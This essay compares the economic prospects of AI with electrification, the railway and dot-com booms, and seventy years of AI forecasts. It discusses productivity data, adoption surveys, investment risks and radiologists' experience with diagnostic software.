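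Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level, because of uncounted investment that accompanied computers and software. Even after this large correction, recent growth remains weak. Official productivity growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017, according to an early draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018). A revised version of the 2018 working paper puts the gap between true and official productivity at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. For the gap to reach 15.9 percent thirteen years later, official figures need only have missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, a quarter of the slowdown. The official figures had also missed some growth before 2004, and correcting both periods in the early draft made the slowdown larger.

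The productivity surge from computers therefore lasted only about a decade, whereas David and Wright regard the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that continued into the 1970s. David was right that computers would eventually raise productivity, but they have not so far brought a period of high growth as long as the one that followed electrification.

### How long technologies take to spread

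Two technologies are a small sample. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay varied widely between countries and between technologies. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

The 45-year figure is an average across rich and poor countries, so it is not a forecast for American firms. A country can also adopt a technology without using it much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, while falling further behind in how widely they end up using them. The trend towards faster adoption is therefore a good reason to expect AI to reach most places quickly, but a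 much weaker reason to expect people to use it intensively soon after it arrives.

### How far AI has spread

The share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in late September and early October 2026, according to Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts the figure at 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees. These figures are hard to compare with those from earlier years because the Bureau changed its question. Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment* that the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods and services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. It then asked about AI in any part of the business, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent.

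Other counts are much higher. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of businesses whose transactions pass through the company Ramp paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this figure as more than half of all businesses. Benaich also describes McKinsey's 2026 survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census figure is the best guide to American business as a whole because the Bureau surveys firms of every size, and most firms are small. It understates AI's share of economic activity, since large firms employ many more people each.

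People at these firms mostly use AI lightly. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week.

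The results so far are correspondingly modest. In McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, no more than before. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten saw no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is less than half a percent a year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate near the bottom of the range for the past two years. That growth is healthy by recent standards, but productivity in American factories grew more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

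The Census figure and the 25 percent of factory power that was electric in 1909 measure different things, so matching them is a poor basis for expecting an AI surge around 2036. The factory figure is a share of all the power that drove machines, while the Census counts a business as an AI user if it has used AI for anything at all in the past two weeks. By a measure closer to the factory one, such as the share of all work that people do with AI, the economy would probably be at an earlier stage. But AI is spreading much faster. Electric motors took ten years to go from under 5 percent to 25 percent of factory power, whereas the share of businesses using AI rose by more than seven percentage points in less than a year.

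### Why AI could be quicker

Firms that want to use AI avoid most of the physical obstacles that held back electric motors. They don't need to rewire a building or wait for a power company to reach them, because they can use AI on the computers and phones they already have. AI suppliers do face those obstacles. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a forecast that data centres' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030. But a few very large companies can build for everyone at once, whereas each factory owner had to replace his own machines.

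AI can also help install itself. Detroit Edison had a limited number of engineers to send to its customers. An AI system that can write software can connect itself to a firm's records, draft new procedures and answer staff questions, and the supply of this help grows with the supply of AI. No earlier general-purpose technology did much of this. If it works well, it would shorten the stage of adoption that was probably the second-slowest in electrification, after the replacement of old buildings.

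Other obstacles have little to do with installation. A hospital that wants AI to take over some of its doctors' decisions has to settle who is liable for mistakes, and managers may resist a reorganisation that abolishes their own departments. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also places many of the limits on AI's power outside the AI systems. A better model does not remove such obstacles, but it increases what organisations miss out on by leaving them in place.

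The history of electrification suggests that new firms may move first. Power companies found it easier to sell electric drive to manufacturers planning new factories than to those who already had their own generators. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more. Unlike a new manufacturer in 1905, a new software or accounting firm does not need to put up a building first. If younger firms can take business from older ones, the economy could reorganise faster than the typical established company does.

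### When the J-curve becomes an excuse

The J-curve is sound accounting, but enthusiasts can easily misuse it. They can credit AI if productivity rises and, if it stagnates, say that firms are making investments the statistics miss. No disappointing figure could then count against AI, and the same defence would work for a technology that was never going to raise productivity. David did not think a surge was guaranteed. Some of the effort firms put into a new technology goes into what he called "blind alleys", and money spent there produces the dip without the later rise.

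The J-curve theory can be tested because it implies that official figures understate productivity growth only while investment is growing faster than the installed stock. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI equipment and infrastructure will rise from about $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031, or roughly 16 percent a year. After the recent steep boom, the stock would keep growing faster than that for some time. If so, official figures should start to overstate productivity growth before 2031, and the J-curve would be hard to use as an explanation for weak growth in those years. The theory could still explain it if firms reorganise later than data centres open, so that uncounted investment is still accelerating, but then there should be evidence that firms are spending more on training and redesign.

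In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose their own test: a technology qualifies as general-purpose only while it leads firms to build valuable uncounted assets. They estimate the value of these assets from share prices, reasoning that when investors value a firm above the value of its recorded assets, the difference largely reflects assets that the accounts leave out. This works if share prices are right. In a boom, investors may be paying too much, and anyone using the method would then mistake their optimism for evidence that firms had reorganised successfully.

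A simpler check is to look at individual firms. The manufacturers whose reports Crocker collected had large gains by 1901, nearly twenty years before the national figures moved. They were enthusiasts speaking at technical meetings, so they may have exaggerated, but they could name the factory and describe what had changed in it. If AI is following the same path, some firms that have rebuilt their work around it should already be much more productive than competitors that have only bought subscriptions. The 2026 surveys mix the two kinds of firm, so an average effect near zero doesn't show whether a few firms have had large gains.

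## Railways, the internet and investors who were right about the technology

A technology can raise productivity without making money for the people who finance it. Customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices, or competitors may build so much capacity that nobody earns a good return. British railway investors learned this in the boom of the 1840s, which *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls by many measures the greatest technology mania in history.

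### The Railway Mania

The first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and about sixty more followed over the next decade. By 1843 interest rates were low and the trains were filling up. In *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, Campbell (2010) reports that between 1843 and 1846 passenger receipts on the ten largest railways rose by 41 percent and goods receipts by 42 percent, while their track grew by only 25 percent. Fares had fallen, and third-class traffic nearly tripled.

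Anyone who wanted to build a railway line needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell. Odlyzko's figures for the mileage Parliament authorised each year are therefore a good measure of excitement about railways.

| Year | Miles of railway authorised |
| --- | --- |
| 1843 | 91 |
| 1844 | 805 |
| 1845 | 2,700 |
| 1846 | 4,538 |
| 1847 | 1,354 |
| 1850 | 8 |

Companies never built some of these lines, and the rest took several years. Shareholders usually paid a deposit and then owed further instalments as the work went on, so they were still paying long after the excitement had passed. Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. That year the railways employed about twice as many construction labourers as the army had soldiers. Odlyzko puts the total cost of the Mania, scaled to the size of the American economy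 when he was writing, at $4 trillion to $5 trillion. Almost all the money came from individuals. By the end few of them were still enthusiastic, but they had spent so much that finishing the lines for a small return seemed better than abandoning them.

Share prices had peaked much earlier. Campbell's index of established railways stood at 1,000 in January 1843, 1,718 in August 1845 and 727 at the end of 1850. By then, an investor who had bought at the peak had lost 58 percent, and dividends offset only a small part of the loss. One who had bought in January 1843 had lost 27 percent, which eight years of dividends probably covered. Both had been right about railways, but the earlier buyer did better because he had paid less.

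Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway. She wrote in 1849 that they had originally cost £50, had once reached £120 and were now worth £20. Charles Darwin's main railway holding was down by only about 55 percent.

In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country but added that "commercially, they are great failures". The country kept the network, and List (2026) points out in *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale* that trains on some of the main lines still use infrastructure from the 1840s. The network was wasteful, and many of the lines that closed in the 1960s were duplicates or could never have paid their way. But Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced an even less efficient system, because so few people understood how demand would develop.

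### How the railway investors went wrong

Promoters hired "traffic takers" to count the people and goods already moving along a route and to estimate how many would use a railway. Odlyzko finds that demand forecasts made in the 1830s were remarkably accurate. The method worked much less well in the 1840s because it did not properly account for competition between railways.

Suppose a railway line costs £1 million to build and earns £70,000 a year, a return of 7 percent. A second company then builds a rival line for another £1 million. More people travel, and total earnings rise to £80,000, which the two companies share equally. Each company now earns 4 percent. That may be enough to justify building the second line, but the extra £1 million has raised total earnings by only £10,000, a return of 1 percent. Passengers gain from the competition, largely at the expense of the first company's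 shareholders.

Investors had also drawn the wrong conclusion from a railway mania in the mid-1830s, which was about half as big and had also collapsed. A few years later, the lines started during that mania were doing well, and people decided that the collapse had come too early. Odlyzko traces the delusions of the 1840s to that experience. Investors who had seen the doubters proved wrong once had some reason to ignore them the second time. The most influential critics also misjudged where the danger lay, so their warnings were unpersuasive and may even have encouraged more investment.

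Campbell disagrees that the market was irrational. He compared about 40 companies in each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850 and asked whether railway shares cost more than others with similar dividends and risk. They did in between 31 and 110 of those weeks, depending on the form of the equation. When he also accounted for each company's later dividend growth, the difference was not statistically significant in any week. He concludes that there was no bubble in the economist's sense of a price above what an asset's fundamentals justify.

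By a rule of thumb from the time, the fall in dividends was large enough to explain the crash. An investment pamphlet of 1845 advised that if money earned 4 percent elsewhere, a £100 share paying £6 a year was worth £150. Average railway dividends peaked at 7.2 percent in July 1847 and were down to 2.9 percent by the end of 1850. By the pamphlet's rule, the value of a £100 share should have fallen from £180 to £72.50, or 60 percent, and the index fell 58 percent from its peak. Fraud is a less convincing explanation. Most of the allegations concerned companies run by one man, George Hudson, and Campbell finds that even his false accounts seem to have begun after the Mania ended.

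Campbell's result does not rule out Odlyzko's. Campbell's test assumes that investors in 1845 foresaw dividend growth they could not have known about. It also covers only railways already running in 1843, while much of the new money went into lines that did not yet exist. Prices seem to have been reasonable if dividends were going to stay high, but Odlyzko argues that investors had good evidence they would not.

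### Fibre-optic cable and dot-coms

Two booms coincided in the late 1990s. Telecoms companies spent heavily on physical infrastructure and licences, while the dot-coms, companies that did business on the web, mostly owned little except a website and a brand. According to Odlyzko, the two biggest real investment disasters of the period were long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States and 3G mobile phone licences in Europe, at roughly 100 billion dollars or euros each. The Railway Mania was more than ten times larger relative to the economy.

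The telecoms forecasts were much cruder than those of the railway traffic takers. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate that would multiply it about 2,000-fold in three years. By the late 1990s it was doubling roughly every year, which would multiply it eightfold in three years. That was still very fast, but far too slow to fill the networks that companies had built for the forecast rate. Many had built them with borrowed money, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 amid an accounting fraud. Railway companies had relied much more on shareholders, so they could stay in business even if those shareholders lost most of their money.

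Investors could also value established railways by their profits, but many dot-coms had none. The *Introduction for Bubbles and Crashes* describes how investors accepted losses at eToys, an online toy shop, because they believed a company should "get big fast" and profits would follow. In February 2000, a few weeks before the crash, investors valued a Yahoo! customer three times as highly as an Amazon customer. Yahoo! sold its main business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion, while Amazon became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The investors were right that people would shop and search online but badly wrong about which company would profit most.

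The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015, although internet use grew throughout.

### Why booms form around real technologies

In 2009 the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi published a model in which share prices soar and crash even though investors behave rationally. At first only a few small companies use a new technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. This uncertainty raises the value of their shares, because a share can rise many times over but can lose no more than its price. Investors can also spread the risk, since someone who owns a little of everything loses almost nothing if one small industry fails.

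If the technology turns out well, the rest of the economy starts to adopt it. The remaining uncertainty about it then affects nearly every company, so investors can no longer protect themselves by diversifying. They demand a higher return for bearing the risk, and share prices fall even though the technology is succeeding.

A simplified example shows both effects. A share will pay a $1 dividend next year, and its price is $1 divided by the difference between the return investors require and the dividend's growth rate. If investors require 10 percent and know that the dividend will grow 4 percent a year, the share is worth $16.67. If growth is instead equally likely to be zero or 8 percent, the average is still 4 percent.

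| Required return | Value if growth is 0% | Value if growth is 8% | Price (average of the two) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $10.00 | $50.00 | $30.00 |
| 12% | $8.33 | $25.00 | $16.67 |

Uncertainty alone nearly doubles the price, from $16.67 to $30. When the risk spreads to the whole economy and investors require a 12 percent return, the price drops by 44 percent, although nobody has learned anything bad about the technology.

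In the model, the risk never becomes economy-wide if hardly anyone adopts the technology, so people who study past booms should find this kind of crash mainly among technologies that succeeded. Investors can't tell in advance which technologies will succeed, so they can't predict the crash either.

The model explains only part of what happened to the railways. The dividend yield, which is the dividend as a share of the price, rose from 3.3 percent in February 1844 to 7.3 percent in October 1848. Investors may have wanted more compensation for risk, or they may have expected dividends to fall. But by the end of 1850 prices were 27 percent lower than in January 1843 and dividends were 33 percent lower, so the yield was roughly back to its January 1843 level and the lasting losses came mostly from disappointing profits.

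Some writers think society benefits from such mistakes. *The bubble triangle* cites the venture capitalist William Janeway, who argues that several valuable technologies would not have been developed without bubbles. That benefit to society is little help to someone deciding whether to buy shares.

### What two counts of past booms found

Two studies in late 2026 tried to estimate how often technology booms end badly. William Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 build-out booms, which are surges of investment in the facilities and equipment a technology needs. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of the peak. The busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026)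 summarises the results.

The 58 percent figure covers only the busts. If three-quarters of booms go bust and half of those busts are at least that severe, the chance of such a fall after any one boom is about three in eight, which is still a large risk. But any measurement from a peak will show some decline, because a peak is by definition followed by lower prices.

A three-year window can also make a good long-term investment look like a failure. Amazon lost more than 90 percent of its value in the dot-com crash, but investors who held on eventually made large gains. The railway boom of the 1830s would probably count as a bust too, although its lines later did well. A sample of 200 booms contains fewer than 200 independent cases, because one recession or credit squeeze can end several at once.

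How researchers choose their cases matters as much as how many they have, because a list of famous crashes would make it look as if every boom ends in a crash. The *Chapter 1 Excerpt for Bubbles and Crashes* describes a sample that deliberately includes innovations with no boom and bust. Gildea's much larger pool of technologies should also help guard against this bias, but it can't ensure that bicycles and nuclear reactors are good comparisons for data centres.

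Deutsche Bank studied 19 technologies over more than 200 years and looked for signals that had come before large falls in share prices. *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial website 中金在线, lists the five signals. AI has triggered three: its leading shares have doubled in two years, they have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50 percent over the same period, and share prices relative to long-run earnings are more than one and a half times their 20-year average. The two it has not triggered are the largest AI companies pulling 25 percent ahead of the average one within two years, and the number of leading AI companies doubling within three. In past cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67 percent.

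The first two signals are hard to count as separate warnings, because shares that double in two years usually also beat the market by a wide margin. Grouping the 19 technologies by how many signals each showed also leaves few cases in each group, so one or two more could easily have changed the 67 percent considerably. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, quotes the bank's analysts as saying that history does not necessarily point to an imminent collapse. They note that recessions or tighter credit usually set off past shake-outs, and they think neither is likely soon.

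The bank also finds that shares in earlier information technologies typically reached their greatest lead over the market about 5.4 years after the technology's launch, and lost half of that lead between the fifth year and the tenth. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, it puts AI's peak in spring 2028. Counting from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, would put the peak in late 2025. AI companies' share of the value of America's hundred largest companies has fallen from 37 percent in 2025 to about 30 percent, though nobody can yet tell whether the 2025 share was the peak. Railways once made up nearly 80 percent of that value.

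Even with a reliable base rate, investors would not know when to sell. Wang and Chen cite research showing that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower average returns. Some booms continue, and investors who sell early miss the gains.

### AI's finances in late 2026

According to Warren and Gildea, AI has two features in common with earlier busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. The main difference is that companies in the earlier busts built ahead of paying customers, which AI companies have so far not done. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

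This is good evidence that present demand is real, but the railways of 1846 would have passed a similar test, because their receipts were growing faster than their track. The trouble came from lines that had not opened yet. For AI, too, the harder question is whether revenue will grow enough to pay for what companies have already agreed to build. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow by 64 percent a year, to 2.7 times its current level, to cover the data centres committed for the next two years. Companies could still cancel some of their chip orders, an option that railway shareholders hardly had once construction was under way.

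Anthropic's accounts can support either side of the argument over whether growth will be fast enough. According to Fortune, the company's securities filing of November 2, 2026 gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew 47 percent in that quarter, whereas growth of 64 percent a year requires only about 13 percent a quarter. But revenue had grown 144 percent in the quarter before. If the quarterly growth rate kept falling by two-thirds, Anthropic's revenue would rise by only about 25 percent over the following year. Growth may not slow so regularly, and one company does not represent the whole industry.

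The company made an operating loss of $567 million, so its customers' payments covered about 97 percent of its operating costs. Few dot-coms came close to that. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and this is the figure most like the railway promoters' plans. It equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitments make sense if revenue keeps multiplying, but they would be very hard to meet if it levelled off soon.

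Suppliers' revenue is weaker evidence of demand for AI than it seems. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, took in $81.6 billion in a single quarter, including $75.2 billion from data centres. Those sales are real and profitable, but they are also its customers' investment spending. An ironworks in 1847 could have had a full order book for rails whether or not passengers would later fill the trains.

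Wang and Chen therefore assess each part of the industry separately. In May 2026 they saw solid support for the largest listed suppliers of infrastructure, and signs of a bubble among highly valued private AI laboratories, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits. This seems better than asking whether "AI" is a bubble. But the strong suppliers depend on orders that the weaker companies help to generate, so the assessment is less reassuring than it first appears.

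### What a crash would leave behind

A 60 percent fall in AI shares would not show that the technology had failed. Railways kept running after 1850 and people kept going online after 2002, even though share prices had collapsed. AI could also prove useful in the long run without justifying the prices that investors are paying now. Railways are still in use, but that does not mean August 1845 was a good time to buy railway shares. The claim that AI is a good investment needs separate evidence about who will earn the profits and how much of those profits current share prices already include.

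The public might also inherit less from an AI crash than it did from the railways. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, expects that after a bust "we will still have the data centres", even if many investors retire with less money. List doubts that the data centres will be worth as much as old track or buried cable, because computers age so quickly. Both are partly right, because the buildings and their grid connections should last for decades but the chips, which account for much of the cost, will not. A company that bought a bankrupt rival's data centre cheaply in 2030 would get a useful building but would probably have to replace much of the equipment inside within a few years.

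## Seventy years of forecasts about AI itself

Researchers have been predicting since the 1950s when AI would work. For most of AI's history, it was unclear whether it would work at all, whereas railway investors knew that trains worked and misjudged who would profit from them. The researchers' record is a direct test of claims about AI's capabilities and doesn't rely on analogies to earlier technologies.

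### What the early researchers promised

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned from examples. After about fifty tries on an IBM 704 computer, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a later version to walk, talk, write and be aware of its own existence. The perceptron was an early neural network that added up weighted signals and adjusted the weights when it got an answer wrong. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks of this kind could not do certain tasks, and money for neural-network research soon became scarce.

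Herbert Simon, whose chess forecast came true thirty years late, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the line to 1965, when a book reprinted it. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts, thinks it sounds more extreme out of context. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This makes his forecast about jobs much milder, but he still said that machines would be able to do the work, and in 1980 they were far from able to.

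Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the quote may not be his, because the reporter was unreliable. The reporter called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot called Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

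The mathematician I. J. Good kept changing his forecast of when a useful artificial brain would arrive, but each estimate put it 16 to 24 years away. In 1959 he guessed that it would take about 20 years, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years.

These men were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In 1972 a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. 27 percent said within 20 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. Some prominent people had doubted the optimists much earlier. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Claude Shannon, the founder of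 information theory, told the same panel that recognising patterns might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job, which is a fair description of a modern neural network.

### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after promises go unmet. Machine translation lost funding first. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the government cancelled all its funding for machine translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. The Pentagon's research agency cut its AI spending at about the same time. Historians disagree about how severe this first winter was. Nils Nilsson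 calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of practical applications kept money coming in.

The applications were mostly expert systems, programs that followed rules taken from human specialists. The first commercial success, R1, checked and completed orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company about $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and America and Britain responded with their own programmes. Sales of AI products and services grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

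AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel where senior scientists warned that expectations were too high. The warning proved correct. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their rules did not cover, and the market for them shrank in the late 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s far short of its goals.

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement about expert systems was mainly about useful software for narrow tasks, so it probably shouldn't count as a second failed forecast of human-level AI. A collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with expert systems. R1 did what its owners wanted, but the people who expected a large industry to grow from programs like it were wrong.

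### Measuring the record

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The predictions varied widely, often by fifty years.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The data gave more support to the second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as all of Good's had. So did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39 percent). The 15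 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to these forecasts.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A prediction made in 1990 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012, so the failures were bound to be mostly old predictions with short deadlines. The forecasters were also an unrepresentative sample. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts in a related collection and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

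Armstrong and Sotala advised readers to become much more uncertain about any predicted date for AI. A forecaster who in 2012 predicted AI in 2040 and took their advice should have put more weight on both 2025 and 2080, rather than just moving the prediction later.

Muehlhauser meant his study to help decide how far past overoptimism should lower present estimates, but he does not give a number. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that researchers became more careful afterwards. He guesses that he might have believed the hype in those years if he had studied the field for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He was especially impressed by a 1965 critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He judged it largely correct, though AI researchers had mostly ignored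 or misrepresented it.

Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy relied on this study. He thought it sensible to discount researchers' claims somewhat because people tend to be overenthusiastic about their own field. But he saw only one clear period in which researchers had overestimated progress, so he found little reason to discount their claims further because of past forecasts. He was right that there had been fewer false alarms than people suppose. But researchers had published so few forecasts with dates after 1973 that their caution was largely untested.

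### Why old failures became a poor guide

Someone in 2016 could have treated the fifteen failed predictions as fifteen separate trials. A simple rule for such cases, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, puts the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures and no successes at

1 / (n + 2)

With fifteen failures, the rule gives 1/17, or about 6 percent. But if all fifteen failed for the same reason, they are closer to a single trial, for which the rule gives 1/3. Neither figure is a serious forecast, but they show that the number of failures matters much less than whether they had a common cause and whether that cause still applies.

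A lack of computing power was one likely common cause of these failures. Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704 that ran the perceptron. If human-level AI needs far more computing power than anyone had in 1980, every forecast with a deadline before then was going to fail, however many people made one. Those failures would be very weak evidence about what happens once the computing power exists.

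The methods had changed too. Open Philanthropy's essay cites a yearly contest in which programs get five guesses to name the object in a photograph. The best program failed on 28.2 percent of the photographs in 2010 and 3.6 percent in 2015, after the contestants had switched to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A trained person failed on 5.1 percent. Errors in transcribing telephone conversations fell from roughly 24 percent to 8 percent over about four years, largely because of deep learning. Another deep-learning system learned to play many Atari video games about as well as people do, without needing adjustment for each game.

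Enthusiasts can always say that this time the methods are different, as the sellers of expert systems could have in 1984, but the claim can be checked. Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, pointed out at the time that those systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. A sceptic who made the same check in 2016 would have found a general method that was new in practice and had greatly improved results in several unrelated fields within five years. That did not prove that human-level AI was close, but it was a good reason to stop treating the failures of the 1960s as evidence that it was far away.

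Armstrong and Sotala came close to this point in 2012. They argued that people can predict results that depend on steady work much better than results that need a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They added that the problem's age hinted that mathematicians were probably not about to solve it. Fourteen years later a mathematician proved it with AI. The problem's age showed how hard it was for people working without AI.

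### Hinton and the radiologists

Forecasters who knew that the methods had changed still expected too much. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped make deep learning possible, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down (Fortune, 2026). He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

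The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether software could learn to diagnose from images, but whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists also depended on many things he knew little about.

The prediction about software began to come true within a year. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a program released in 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. But most detected only one condition in one type of scan, so a radiologist would have needed dozens to cover a day's work. About 60 percent dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans. Accuracy could also drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital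 used a model trained on another hospital's images.

Anyone forecasting the effect of AI on radiology in 2016 could have learned more from radiologists' earlier experience with software than from the history of looms or tractors. In 1998 regulators approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which doctors using it did better than doctors alone. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying $7 extra for each mammogram read with it, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 percent of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. One reason may be that doctors relied on it too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it found 68 percent. The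 gap was widest for cancers the software had missed. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

Law and insurance were also obstacles. American regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis unless a doctor has reviewed it, partly because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.

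Even software that read every scan perfectly would have left radiologists with plenty to do. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software took over all the interpretation and the other work grew in step with the number of scans, the same staff could handle about 1.56 times as many scans (1/0.64), so demand would have to rise by 56 percent to keep them all busy. Between 2000 and 2008, after hospitals had replaced film with digital images and results came back much faster, scans per insured American rose by 60 percent.

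The 36 percent figure is from hospital staff. As a reader commented under Mousa's article, many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. Extra demand would protect them much less.

Demand for radiologists has held up well so far. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and average pay was $520,000, up 48 percent in ten years without adjusting for inflation. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, in Radiology Business, reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 percent since 2016, to 400. Mayo is one prosperous hospital, though, and Fortune puts the growth in the number of radiologists at only about 10 percent in a decade. Still, a student who followed Hinton's advice would have missed a well-paid career in an understaffed field.

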